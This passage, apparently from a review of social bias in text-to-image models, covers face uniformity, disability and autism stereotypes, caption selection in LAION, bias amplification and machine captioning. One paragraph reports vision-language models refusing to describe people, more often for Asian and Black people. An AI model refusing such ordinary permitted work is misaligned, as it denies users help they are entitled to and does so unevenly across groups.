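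Mucher and colleagues tested more recent models, with more mixed results. In all three models, images of people whom a classifier labeled Black were more alike than those of other races. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo made White faces more uniform than Asian ones, with homogeneity gaps of 0.107 and 0.065. Bias in the network that measured similarity probably doesn't explain this, because it tends to make White faces look more different from each other. The White gap could be large partly because White faces differed more from other groups' faces. And because the prompts didn't name a race, the groups may also differ in ways other than race.

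The same model had the widest range of skin tones of the three, but its faces, and its images overall, were the most similar when compared by their embeddings. One measure of diversity isn't enough, because an audit of skin tone alone would have ranked this model first.

### A comparison with real photographs

Geradts's study offers the best check on whether generated faces are too uniform, although its main purpose was to find out whether synthetic faces could be used to test face recognition systems, which increasingly supply evidence in court. Such a test would not be a fair measure of a system if the synthetic faces for some group all looked alike.

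The prompts combined 18 ancestry groups with gender and five age bands, and randomly varied details such as hair, glasses, build and skin tone. Geradts then used a recognition system to filter out faces that were too similar to another one. Despite the varied prompts, this removed 70% of the West African faces from Z-Image-Turbo, compared with 26% of the Northern European faces.

The recognition system might have caused part of that difference, so Geradts compared the similarity within each synthetic group with that within the corresponding group of FairFace photographs. Groups whose faces scored as more alike in the synthetic images generally did so in the real photographs too. On its own, a ranking of groups by uniformity, like the one from AlDahoul and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence about the image model. Even after this correction, the excess uniformity of the non-White groups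 relative to real faces was about twice that of the White groups.

Another model, FLUX.2 klein, produced faces that were much more alike overall when given 1,008 of the same descriptions. Their mean similarity was 0.33, compared with 0.15 for Qwen-Image-2512, and Geradts discarded 40% of them as near-duplicates. But the excess similarity was almost the same for White and non-White groups, at a ratio of 1.1 compared with 2.2 for Qwen. A developer who looked only at gaps between groups would therefore prefer FLUX.2 klein, even though its faces were less varied overall.

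Geradts also made "twins" by using the same description twice with different starting noise, which is supposed to produce a different person. The descriptions were detailed and asked for passport photos, so some resemblance is natural, but the recognition systems accepted the two images as the same person in 47% to 66% of comparisons.

### Wheelchairs, puzzles and other symbols

The largest of these audits covers disability. Lichtenberg and colleagues built INCLUDE-BENCH, a set of 352 prompts about people who are, for example, blind, deaf, "mobility impaired" or just "disabled". Some add a setting or an activity, such as visiting a museum or reading a book, and matching prompts leave out the disability. Seventeen models each made 20 images per prompt, 119,680 in total. The researchers excluded cognitive disabilities because they are harder to see.

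When a prompt said "disabled" or "mobility impaired", every model mostly drew people in wheelchairs. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite US statistics in which 28.7% of adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility disability. So fewer than half of disabled American adults have trouble getting around, and many of those don't use a wheelchair. For "disabled", then, the models draw a distinctive minority as if it were nearly the whole group. Lichtenberg and colleagues explain this with Bordalo and colleagues' theory of stereotypes. The pictures fit that theory, but they don't show what in the models causes the pattern.

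Images of disabled people were also less varied than images from the matching prompts, and the difference was greatest for "disabled" and "mobility impaired". When the researchers sorted all the images of people into ten clusters, the two wheelchair clusters had the lowest Vendi scores (a measure of variety), at 1.96, compared with 2.86 for the most varied cluster. But a cluster of mostly young men in glasses, reading and studying, scored only 2.05, which weakens the comparison.

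Adding "mobility impaired" to the prompt also changed who appeared in the pictures. Older White women appeared almost 20 times as often, and young Asian men only a tenth as often. Disability becomes more common with age, so some shift toward older people is accurate. A ratio of 20 can also come from a small baseline. If older White women made up one in 200 images without the phrase, they would make up about one in ten images with it.

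Lichtenberg and colleagues also used CLIP to score the images for warmth and competence. The Stereotype Content Model predicts that disabled people are seen as high in warmth and low in competence, but the wheelchair groups scored low on both. It's unclear how much this result reflects the images themselves, since it depends on what CLIP associates with warmth.

The wheelchair images also had the highest CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt. The cluster of mostly men in wheelchairs scored 0.24, while a cluster of women cooking, shopping and doing similar activities, many of whom were described in the prompts as deaf or blind, scored 0.16. Anyone who used this score to pick the best picture of a disabled person would tend to pick one with a wheelchair.

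Models also stereotype religious groups. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) describes models marking a Christian character with a cross, a Jewish one with a kippah and a Mormon one with a white shirt and tie. These markers make a character's religion recognizable, but they leave out members of the group who don't wear them.

Autism has no such visible sign, but models add one anyway. Wodziński and colleagues gave 53 prompts about autism to older and newer versions of several models. Coders gave each image one point for each of ten stereotypes it showed, including puzzle pieces, the color blue, isolation, and a subject who was white, male or young. Control images, made from matching prompts that didn't mention autism, scored much lower with every model. Even so, 220 of the 265 control images got at least one point, because any picture of a white man gets two.

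Newer models were no better overall. Stable Diffusion improved from an average of 3.9 points to 2.7, but DALL-E worsened from 2.9 to 3.5 and the others changed less. The images showed 281 males and 86 females, which may not be an exaggeration, since the ratio is close to that among people with an autism diagnosis. Wodziński and colleagues argue that doctors underdiagnose autism in women, in which case the models are reproducing a skew in the diagnoses. The puzzle pieces don't reflect any similar pattern among autistic people, yet they were among the most common features of the autism images and appeared in only four of the controls.

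### Who decides what counts as a stereotype?

Two of the researchers on the autism study are autistic, and autistic people helped write its prompts. INCLUDE-BENCH had no disabled annotators because of its size, and it relied on other AI models to describe the pictures. The annotators for *ViSAGe* identified with various nationalities but all lived in the United States.

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, argue that people from a culture should be the ones to evaluate pictures of it. They reviewed 27 studies and found that many used measurable stand-ins for culture, such as skin tone, food or clothing, often without defining culture. They developed a method that combines scores with open-ended questions. The project involved 59 people from 19 countries, and evaluators from eight countries tried the method on pictures of their own cultures.

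The evaluators' judgments differed within countries as well as between them, so an average score would hide disagreement. An outsider may see a hat or a house as a cliché when some locals find it ordinary. Kiden and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that automated scores of cultural representation don't match human perceptions, but that human ratings are often hard to repeat.

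### Which models the findings cover

Image models change quickly, and some of the most cited results concern models that few people would now choose.

| Study | Image models | Group named in the prompt | Comparison with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nationality | None |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | SDXL | Race | None for similarity |
| Wilson and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL | 93 stigmatized identities | Face photographs, but not separated by identity |
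| Wodziński and colleagues | Several, up to Midjourney 7 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Autism | Sex ratio of diagnoses |
| Mucher and colleagues | Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Flux Schnell | None; a classifier labels race afterward | Census, for group shares only |
| Lichtenberg and colleagues | 17, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2-dev, Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1-mini | Disability | None for variety |
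| Geradts | Z-Image-Turbo, Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2 klein | Ancestry | Face photographs for each group |

The figure of 121 out of 135 nationalities and the images of rich Bangladeshis who looked poor come only from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Jha and colleagues expected other models to behave similarly but left the test to later work. The closest study of a newer model is Alsudais's work on traditional dress, which included Gemini 3 Pro Preview but had no prompts for the opposite of a stereotype. AlDahoul and colleagues' finding about Middle Eastern faces also comes from only one model, SDXL.

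The evidence for newer models is strongest on wheelchairs, which dominated in all 17 models that Lichtenberg and colleagues tested, and on excessively similar faces, which Geradts found with several recent open models. There is less evidence on the commercial systems that most people use. Imagen 4 Fast, Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1-mini all date from 2025, but Mucher and colleagues chose Imagen 4 Fast because it was quick and cheap, and a company's best model might do better or worse.

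## What captions teach the model about a group

A text-to-image model learns what "Mexican" looks like from the training images whose captions contain the word. When a photograph shows Mexicans but its caption doesn't mention their nationality, the model learns about "a man", "a wedding" or "an office" instead. So if people mention nationality more often when captioning some kinds of picture than others, the model learns about the group from a skewed sample, even if the photographs as a whole represent the group accurately.

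Take the imaginary country again, where 20% of people wear a traditional robe, and suppose that 100 photographs reflect this exactly. Captions name the country in 60% of the pictures with robes and in 10% of the rest. (These rates are invented.)

| | Caption names the country | Caption doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robe | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Shirt and trousers | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Twelve of the 20 captioned pictures show robes, so a model that copied its training data perfectly would put 60% of the country's people in robes. In general, if p is the true share, and captions name the group at rate a when the feature is present and rate b when it is absent, the share q that the model learns is given by

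q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × (a / b)

In this example, the odds of a robe rise from 1:4 to 6:4. The naming rates have the same role as the weights h(t) in Bordalo and colleagues' formula for human stereotypes, but here the distortion is in the data, so nobody has to hold a false belief about the country.

Whether this selection also reduces variety depends on how common the stereotypical feature already was. In the example, the chance that two pictures differ in dress rises from 32% to 48%. But if half of the photographs had originally shown robes, the same naming rates would have raised that share to 86%, and the chance that two pictures differ would have fallen from 50% to 24%.

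Captions would also have to be extremely selective about when they mention Mexico to explain why 99 of Midjourney's 100 images of Mexicans showed a sombrero or similar hat. Even if 20% of all photographs of Mexicans showed such a hat, which is surely too high, captions would have to mention Mexico about 400 times as often for photographs with the hat as for those without it.

### When people mention a group

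People describing a picture leave out most of what they see and write about what seems worth mentioning, a tendency called reporting bias. Linguists have a related idea, markedness, in which departures from a default category get a label but the default needs none.

*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, German and Dutch descriptions of the same 1,014 photographs. In all three languages, paid workers often described non-white people with words like "black" or "Asian", but rarely mentioned that someone was white. The Dutch and German workers did so only to contrast that person with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture. The English descriptions had five exceptions to this pattern.

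Workers tended to mention ethnicity when the people pictured wore traditional clothing, as with Southeast Asian dancers or Scotsmen in kilts. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that such clothes are meant to signal membership of a group, so a caption can reasonably mention the group. They also suspect that some workers mentioned ethnicity because the picture was dull and they had to write something.

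The default depends on who writes the caption. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite a photograph of a woman taking a picture. English-speaking workers called her "Asian", while Chinese workers called her "middle-aged". In another project, Japanese workers used words like "foreign" so often for pictures from Europe and the United States that the researchers changed the instructions to prevent this.

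The language of the training data matters because it may affect who describes a group. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on the English-language part of LAION-5B, about 2.3 billion image-caption pairs. A Mexican who posts a photograph of a cousin will probably write in Spanish and has little reason to mention Mexico, so English captions containing the word "Mexican" may come disproportionately from outsiders or from people addressing them. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) found that keeping only English pairs harmed cultural understanding in models that match images with text and put poorer communities at a disadvantage, but it didn't test image generators.

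*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) measured how often captions mention race in COCO, a collection of photographs described by paid workers. Other workers labeled the apparent skin color and gender of 28,315 people in the photographs. The captions mentioned race for an estimated 0.03% of people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black. The rate was 18 times higher for people who appeared Black, but still so low that a model learning words for race from such captions would learn them from a tiny and possibly unusual fraction of the pictures.

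Neither study measured how often captions name a group when people wear traditional dress compared with when they don't, so there are no real figures to replace the invented 60% and 10%. In both studies, paid workers described pictures for strangers, whereas most web captions come from people selling something, reporting news or sharing a photograph.

### What LAION-400M contains

The largest study of web captions is *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025). LAION-400M is a smaller, earlier collection by the makers of LAION-5B. It has no labels for gender or race, so the researchers made their own to study who appears in the images and which words accompany them.

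First, a program found the people in every image and drew a box around each one. After discarding very small boxes, Girrbach and colleagues were left with about 200 million people in 108 million images. Three vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image, then labeled the apparent gender and race of people in a sample. The researchers kept mainly the cases where all three agreed, used them to train a smaller classifier, and ran that classifier on the full collection.

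To check the results, two people labeled 648 of the images by hand. For race, the average agreement between the classifier and a human was 0.638, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two humans agreed only slightly more, at 0.654. They often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. The classifier never confused men with women, although it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when a human had labeled it unclear.

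To find examples of each group for the race classifier, Girrbach and colleagues searched for captions that contained a related country or term, then kept only people on whom the three models agreed. Caption selection therefore affected the classifier too, and it may recognize a Middle Eastern man in a headscarf more easily than one in a business suit.

About 42% of the people were men and 35% were women, with the rest unclear or mixed. About 28% appeared White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half had no clear race label, so all the non-White groups together made up under a quarter. A model therefore has far fewer examples to show it the range of people in each of those groups than it has for White people, even counting those whose captions don't name the group.

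Girrbach and colleagues also looked for the topics most closely tied to each group. They had a vision-language model describe each person, grouped the descriptions by topic, and calculated the pointwise mutual information between an identity i and a topic t:

PMI(i, t) = log [P(i, t) / (P(i)·P(t))]

The fraction inside the logarithm divides how common the topic is for the group by how common it is for everyone, so it is similar to a likelihood ratio. The table lists some of the highest-scoring topics, as the researchers summarized them.

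| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Basketball, football, assault or injury | Gymnastics, poverty and hunger, beauty |
| East Asian | Anime and comics, martial arts, Chinese culture | Anime and comics, Chinese culture, Asian car brands |
| Latino | Bull and horse riding, luxury cars, Mormonism | Off-road motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, the military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
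| South Asian | Kabaddi (a team sport), cricket, Bollywood | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, sepak takraw (a ball game), martial arts | Markets, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
| White | Ice hockey, aging, management | Pregnancy, flowers, surfing |

The topics for White people include ordinary parts of life, like aging and pregnancy, while many of the topics for other groups are about a region's religion, sport or culture. Many of these resemble the stereotypes in generated images. But a topic can score high and still be rare. Sepak takraw is near the top for Southeast Asians because hardly anyone else plays it, though most pictures of Southeast Asians may have nothing to do with it. The topics also come from machine-written descriptions of people, not from the images' web captions.

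For their analysis of crime, Girrbach and colleagues searched the web captions for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching images with those in the whole collection. The share of men was 57% higher in the matching images, the share of Black people 51% higher, and the share of Middle Eastern people 206% higher, or about triple. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower. Middle Eastern people also had the highest share of negatively worded captions, at 40% of those that weren't neutral.

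These associations are most relevant to prompts that don't name a group, such as "a criminal". They could explain why an early version of Stable Diffusion drew a "terrorist" with brown skin and a beard. They are weaker evidence about what the model draws for "a Middle Eastern man", because that depends on everything in the pictures whose captions name the group, and most of those captions don't mention crime.

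### How much of a model's skew the data predicts

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether the data predicts what models do. They took more than 2,600 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and found the proportion of women in the images whose captions contained each word. They compared this with the proportion of women in about 100 usable pictures for each word made by two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A linear fit explained 63% to 64% of the variation between words. For CLIP, the network that matches images with text, the figure was between 57% and 71%, depending on the test images. The researchers summarize these results by saying that the data predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

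It would be a mistake to conclude that the remaining 30–40% comes from the model exaggerating its data. Suppose that the training images for three jobs show 30%, 50% and 70% women, and the model's pictures show 10%, 50% and 90%. A straight line predicts the output perfectly, yet the model has doubled both skews. The fit shows that words linked with women in the data tend to produce women in the pictures, and says little about whether the skew grew. (The Stable Diffusion models also learned from parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers assume is similar to LAION-400M.)

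The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with non-White people. The strongest evidence linking this dataset to a model's output is therefore about gender in neutral prompts. There is no equivalent figure for how closely generated pictures of "a Mexican person" match the images captioned "Mexican".

### The bias amplification paradox

To find out whether a model exaggerates its data, researchers have to compare the size of the skew before and after training. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for 62 occupations. For each one, they sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned the job, and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 make 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If T is the percentage of women in the training images and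 G is the percentage in the generated ones, then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive number means the output is further from an even split than the data was. The average was 12.57 percentage points, so the model appeared to make the skew much worse. This is odd, because training rewards the model for matching the data.

Part of the explanation is that about 60% of the captions stated a gender, while none of the prompts did. People were also more likely to state the gender when it was unexpected. Captions gave it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

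This affects what the model learns to draw for "a mechanic". Suppose that 20% of the mechanics in the training images are women. At these rates, women are only about 10% of the mechanics whose captions don't state a gender, because most captions for women use a phrase like "female mechanic". A model that reproduced its data faithfully would then draw a woman about 10% of the time for "a mechanic". The real figures for engineers are similar. Women appeared in 25% of all the training images, in 10% of those with no gender word in the caption, and in 10% of the generated images.

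Captions also contained details that the prompts lacked, and sometimes used a word in a different sense. In many captions, "president" meant the head of a company or club, but the short prompt usually produced an image of a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) | Range across the four prompts |
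|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 to 17.57 |
| Those with no gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 to 13.58 |
| Those closest to the prompt in meaning | 6.76 | 3.59 to 12.62 |
| Closest in meaning, with no gender words | 4.35 | 1.11 to 8.72 |

About a third of the apparent amplification remained after both corrections, but the amount varied widely between prompts. It was too small to distinguish from zero for "A photo of the face of…" but almost nine points for "A portrait photo of…". Small changes in wording could also reverse the gender skew. "A portrait photo of an attorney" mostly produced men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" mostly produced women.

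In a final test, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions that didn't state a gender. Both are small but statistically distinguishable from zero. They describe this result as a lower bound, since people don't write prompts that match training captions word for word.

The correction moves most of the blame from how the model generates images to the captions, but anyone who types "a mechanic" still gets almost no women. Although the study covers only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, later models are also strongly skewed. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and found that women made up about 3% of the people shown mowing lawns and 88% of those looking after babies. It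 didn't compare the images with the training data, so it doesn't show how much of the skew came from captions.

### What the paradox means for group prompts

Captions can distort what a model learns about a group in two ways. Writers are more likely to mention the group when a picture shows clothing such as robes or sombreros. They also choose which other details to mention. If they write "Indian woman" for women but just "Indian" for many men, the pictures labeled only "Indian" will mostly show men. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the people in pictures whose captions include "Indian" are women, and that captions state the gender of 90% of the women and 40% of the men. Only 14% of the people with no stated gender would then be women. A prompt like "an Indian person" could therefore produce mostly men, even though the training set has equal numbers of men and women. The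 same could happen with age if captions tend to mention that someone is young.

Any claim that a model amplifies a stereotype therefore needs a stated baseline. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about studies that compare generated images with official statistics. Such a comparison can show that the images misrepresent the world, but it can't show whether the model exaggerated a bias in its training data or copied it.

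Suppose that a model puts robes on 75% of people from the imaginary country. That is 55 points above the true share of 20%, but only 15 points above the 60% in the captioned pictures. If captions that say nothing except the country's name go with robes 75% of the time, the model has added nothing. A developer would need to fix the captions in the last case, whereas in the others, changes to how the model generates images might help as well. (Seshadri and colleagues' formula wouldn't work here, because it measures distance from 50%. That makes sense for gender but not for robes, and moving from 20% to 75% would count as a slight improvement.)

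The audits of group prompts compared the generated images with real people or with each other, or made no comparison. To find out whether Stable Diffusion exaggerated its data, someone would have to collect the training images with captions like "a Mexican person" and compare how often sombreros appear in those and in the generated images. This is feasible for early versions of Stable Diffusion because LAION's captions are public, but outsiders can't do it for Midjourney.

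### When a machine writes the captions

Much of the evidence so far is about captions written by people, but many newer models, like Lens, learn from captions written by a vision-language model. According to Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, this practice is now standard. *Z-Image* (2025), a report on an image model from Alibaba, describes generating captions this way for every image in the main training phase, with a mixture of tags, short phrases and long descriptions.

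In principle, this could remove the selection effect. If a captioner named the country in every picture, or in a random half of them, the model would train on a fair sample of that country's people. But a captioner often can't tell where someone is from. Where a web caption might say "my cousin in Guadalajara", a captioner working only from the pixels might write "a man in a blue shirt at a kitchen table", and the picture would no longer teach the model anything about Mexicans.

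Captions are most likely to keep the group's name when something visible in the picture signals the group, such as traditional dress. In the example, suppose a captioner still names the country in 60% of the pictures with robes but in no others. Every picture whose caption names the country would then show a robe, up from 60%.

Girrbach and colleagues print four of the descriptions from their study, all written by a model called InternVL3. Three describe people by their hair and clothes, such as a woman with long black hair and a dark blazer, without mentioning race or nationality. The fourth describes a person's white robe and headscarf as "traditional Middle Eastern attire". Four examples chosen for a figure can't show how common this pattern is, but mentioning a group only when someone wears its traditional clothing would make selection worse.

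Developers' instructions to the captioner also affect what captions leave out. *MONET* (2026), an open training set, used four captioning models with minimal requests such as "Describe this image", so whether a caption mentions ethnicity depends on the model. Oh and colleagues told their captioner to describe people by visible attributes only. This should prevent some bad guesses, but it also excludes the group's name from captions of people who don't visibly belong to it. *Z-Image* takes a more promising approach to this problem by giving the captioner information that came with the image, so that captions can keep facts not visible in the picture.

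Older captioners dropped group words too. Zhao and colleagues tested six trained on COCO and found no racial terms in the output of five. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, since one system never used "Japanese", which appeared 69 times in the training captions, but did use "soaked" and "uncooked", which were about as rare. The sixth system used racial or cultural terms for 14 images, and for 10 of those the human captions had none. It called a crowd watching a horse and carriage "indians" and mentioned a "mexican restaurant" in its caption for a picture of a farmers' market.

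Some models refuse to describe people, and they refuse more often for some groups than for others. *VISTA* (2026) tested six vision-language models with questions about people in pictures. Qwen2-VL declined for 51% of Asian people and 35% of Black people, while Phi-3.5-Vision declined for 65% of Asian people and 49% of Middle Eastern people. The other four almost never refused. Captioning is a different task from answering questions, but a cautious captioning model could leave out some groups more than others.

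#### Guessed and standardized groups

If a captioner does name a group, it may name the wrong one. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on the FairFace photographs. When the faces were closely cropped, LLaVA gave the expected label for 99% of East Asian people but only 8% of Southeast Asian people, 22% of Middle Eastern people and 24% of Latino people. When the crop included some background, the figure for Latino people rose to 52%, while the figure for White people fell from 80% to 62%.

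So the surroundings influenced the guess. If a captioner labels people as Latino partly because of the street behind them, an image model trained on its captions will learn the word "Latino" from pictures with that kind of street. A Latino person photographed in an ordinary office would be more likely to get another label or none.

Machine captions also tend to resemble one another. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), about another image model, lists this as a limitation, along with poor knowledge of specific people, places and things. In one public collection that Oh and colleagues examined, 91% of the captions began with one of 100 five-word openings. A repeated opening like "The image shows" is probably harmless, but if captions described every kind of robe as "traditional attire", the model would not learn words for the differences between them.

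*Polytropos* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether machine descriptions replace a particular thing with a typical one. Five vision-language models described 374 museum objects, and an image generator made pictures from the descriptions. The pictures were slightly more typical of the objects' cultures than the original photographs were, and less like the actual objects. Another model, asked which culture each image came from, gave the museum's answer for 55% to 59% of the generated pictures and 52% of the photographs. It identified the specific object in only 0.49% of the generated pictures, compared with 2.67% of the photographs.

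Some of that might come from the image generator, but the study included a control. Curators had written descriptions of 230 of the objects, and pictures made from those were no more recognizable as belonging to the culture than the photographs were (52% and 53%), while pictures made from machine descriptions of the same objects scored between 53% and 58%. The effect is modest, and on the full set it was statistically clear for only two of the five models. The objects were also not people, and Jiang and colleagues used the descriptions as prompts, not as training captions.

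There is more evidence on gender. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared human captions from COCO with three sets that language models had expanded. A classifier could guess a person's gender better from the expanded captions than from the human ones, by 1.2 points for captions averaging 17 words or word pieces, 14.3 points for those averaging 40, and 17.4 points for those averaging 166. The longest captions also got the gender wrong in 2.5% of cases, and 21% of them mentioned at least one object that wasn't there. Longer captions left more room for details that the language model had learned to associate with the scene. The human captions scored zero on all these measures because they were the standard for comparison, so the study can't show that they were free of stereotypes.

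There is little direct evidence about group prompts, because these studies examined the captions or the models that wrote them. None trained an image model on the captions and then prompted it with "a Mexican person". A good test would train the same model twice on the same images, once with web captions and once with machine captions, and compare the results for group prompts. A simpler first step would be to measure how often a captioner states a person's nationality, separately for people in traditional dress and everyone else, which would give real values for a and b. This would adapt the reveal rate (how often a captioner states a person's gender) from *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026).

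Long captions may also make the training text less like users' prompts, which can be as short as "an Indian person". A caption as long as those used for Lens would normally describe the person's clothes, age and surroundings, so the model has had little training in generating these details from a group's name alone.

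## How a group's name affects the whole image

In the prompt "a Mexican person", the word "Mexican" can affect the clothes, background and lighting as well as the person, because the denoiser uses the whole prompt to generate every part of the image.

### How a word reaches the picture

In CLIP and similar text encoders, the vector for each word also carries information about the words before it, so "person" has a different vector in "a Mexican person" than in "a person". The encoder involves no randomness, so unless a prompt rewriter changes the wording, a hundred requests for "a Mexican person" use identical vectors, and the images differ only because of the noise.

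Versions of Stable Diffusion up to SDXL pass these vectors to the denoiser through cross-attention. The denoiser treats the image as a grid of patches. It computes a query vector q for each patch, and a key k and a value v for each word. The patch then receives a weighted mixture of the values:

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key or query. The weights aⱼ are always above zero and add up to 1, so every word contributes to every patch. If a patch of wall scores 0 for "a", 0 for "person" and −1 for "Mexican", then "Mexican" still supplies 16% of the mixture. Real encoders also add start and end markers, which receive some of the weight. Other layers then pass information between patches, so a sombrero in one place can affect the street behind it.

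*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu et al., 2022) added up these weights across layers and steps to map where each word influenced pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0. On average, 38% of the area an adjective influenced lay outside the area influenced by the noun it described.

Tang and colleagues also changed one adjective in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" while keeping the attention weights fixed. With "wooden", the shed became wooden too, and with "metallic" it turned gray. The change must therefore have come from the values, either the adjective's own or those of later words like "shed", which the encoder had mixed with it. These are a few chosen examples, and the researchers point out that a rusty shovel may well belong in a rusty place. But "Mexican" is an adjective too, and it could affect the background in the same way.

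In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) took captions containing "person", replaced that word with "woman" or "man", and generated images for all three versions from the same starting noise. Objects named in the prompt mostly appeared equally often for women and men, but objects the model added did not. In one set of images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, 89% of the families detected by software were in pictures for "woman", and 91% of the baseball teams were in pictures for "man". Photographs in the training data may well have similar patterns, but Wu and colleagues didn't check.

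### Cars, cups and teddy bears

In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied images of objects with no people in them. They compared prompts like "car for women, one product only, no people" with a plain version that named no group. The audit covered eight kinds of object, nine groups and five models (GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and SDXL), with 20 images per prompt and 8,000 in total.

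GPT-4o labeled eight attributes of each image, such as the object's color and the background. A human checker agreed with 92% of a sample of these labels. For each attribute, Choi and colleagues then compared the distribution P from the plain prompt with the distribution Q from the group prompt, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

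The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. For example, GPT Image-1 made only silver toasters from the plain prompt, but 90% of its toasters for women were light pink. Assuming the other 10% were silver, the divergence for color is 0.76. A group's score is the average over all eight attributes.

| Group in the prompt | Average divergence from the plain prompt | Lowest and highest model |
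|---|---|---|
| Middle-aged | 0.222 | 0.196 to 0.242 |
| White | 0.234 | 0.186 to 0.279 |
| Men | 0.266 | 0.189 to 0.327 |
| Asian | 0.269 | 0.217 to 0.320 |
| Young adults | 0.270 | 0.203 to 0.317 |
| Black | 0.284 | 0.225 to 0.325 |
| Latinx | 0.291 | 0.250 to 0.326 |
| Women | 0.295 | 0.230 to 0.385 |
| Elderly | 0.302 | 0.214 to 0.382 |

With a plain prompt that named no group, the car, cup or clock was most like the versions for middle-aged and White people, although in Qwen-Image and SDXL it was closest to the version for men. The differences between groups are small, and the scores are quite noisy. SDXL scored 0.203 for middle-aged people, yet a statistical test found no clear difference from the plain prompt for any of the eight objects. But in GPT Image-1, 70 of the 72 combinations of group and object differed clearly from the plain prompt. The audit also had no prompt like "car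 for people", so part of each score may come from mentioning any buyer, whatever the group.

Some of the changes seem to come from words with more than one meaning. GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image made every car for White people white, and Qwen-Image made every backpack for Black people black. The models probably drew on the color meanings of "White" and "Black", much as Midjourney drew on the other meaning of "Indian" when it produced feathered headdresses. Double meanings can't explain why all of FLUX's laptops for women were rose gold. Imagen and FLUX responded to "cup for women" with menstrual cups, which Choi and colleagues consider the most extreme bias in the study, but that seems a fairly reasonable reading of an odd phrase.

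In 852 cases, all 20 images had the same value for an attribute. The paper gives this as 26.6% of the combinations of model, object and group, but that percentage is correct only if each attribute is counted separately and prompts that name no group are included (852 of 3,200). Those prompts often gave uniform results too. For example, GPT Image-1 made only sedans for "car" and only hatchbacks for "car for young adults". Naming the group changed the type of car, but it can't have removed the variety, because the prompt "car" already produced only one type.

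The audit is good evidence that naming a group in a prompt can change how things other than people look. It can't show how this happens, especially in commercial systems, where a prompt rewriter may have added some of the details.

### Looking inside the model

Counting what appears in pictures can't show where a bias is within the model, although people sometimes describe such counts as if they could. The full title of *T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) places societal bias in the models' "latent space", or internal representations, but the study counted people in 5,000 finished pictures of ten professions. To find where a group's name has its effect, researchers have to examine the encoder and denoiser, and preferably change something in them.

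The text encoder processes the prompt first. Wu and colleagues compared the vectors for their matched prompts and found that "person" was closer to "man" than to "woman". In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the similarities were 0.931 and 0.909. The denoiser's output and the finished images showed the same pattern, and they conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding. That is plausible, but they didn't alter the embeddings to see whether the pictures changed. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, the similarities were 0.982 and 0.980, and it's hard to know whether such a small gap affects the denoiser.

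*BiasMap* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) examined attention, using a method that calculates where a word would have acted in a picture even if the prompt didn't contain it. The method can map both "woman" and "doctor" onto a picture of "a doctor", and the area that both words cover is then divided by the area that either covers. The paper reports that methods for balancing how often each group appears often leave this overlap in place. It's unclear how much that matters, because a doctor's gender and profession both show on the doctor's body, so the two maps should overlap even in a model with no bias.

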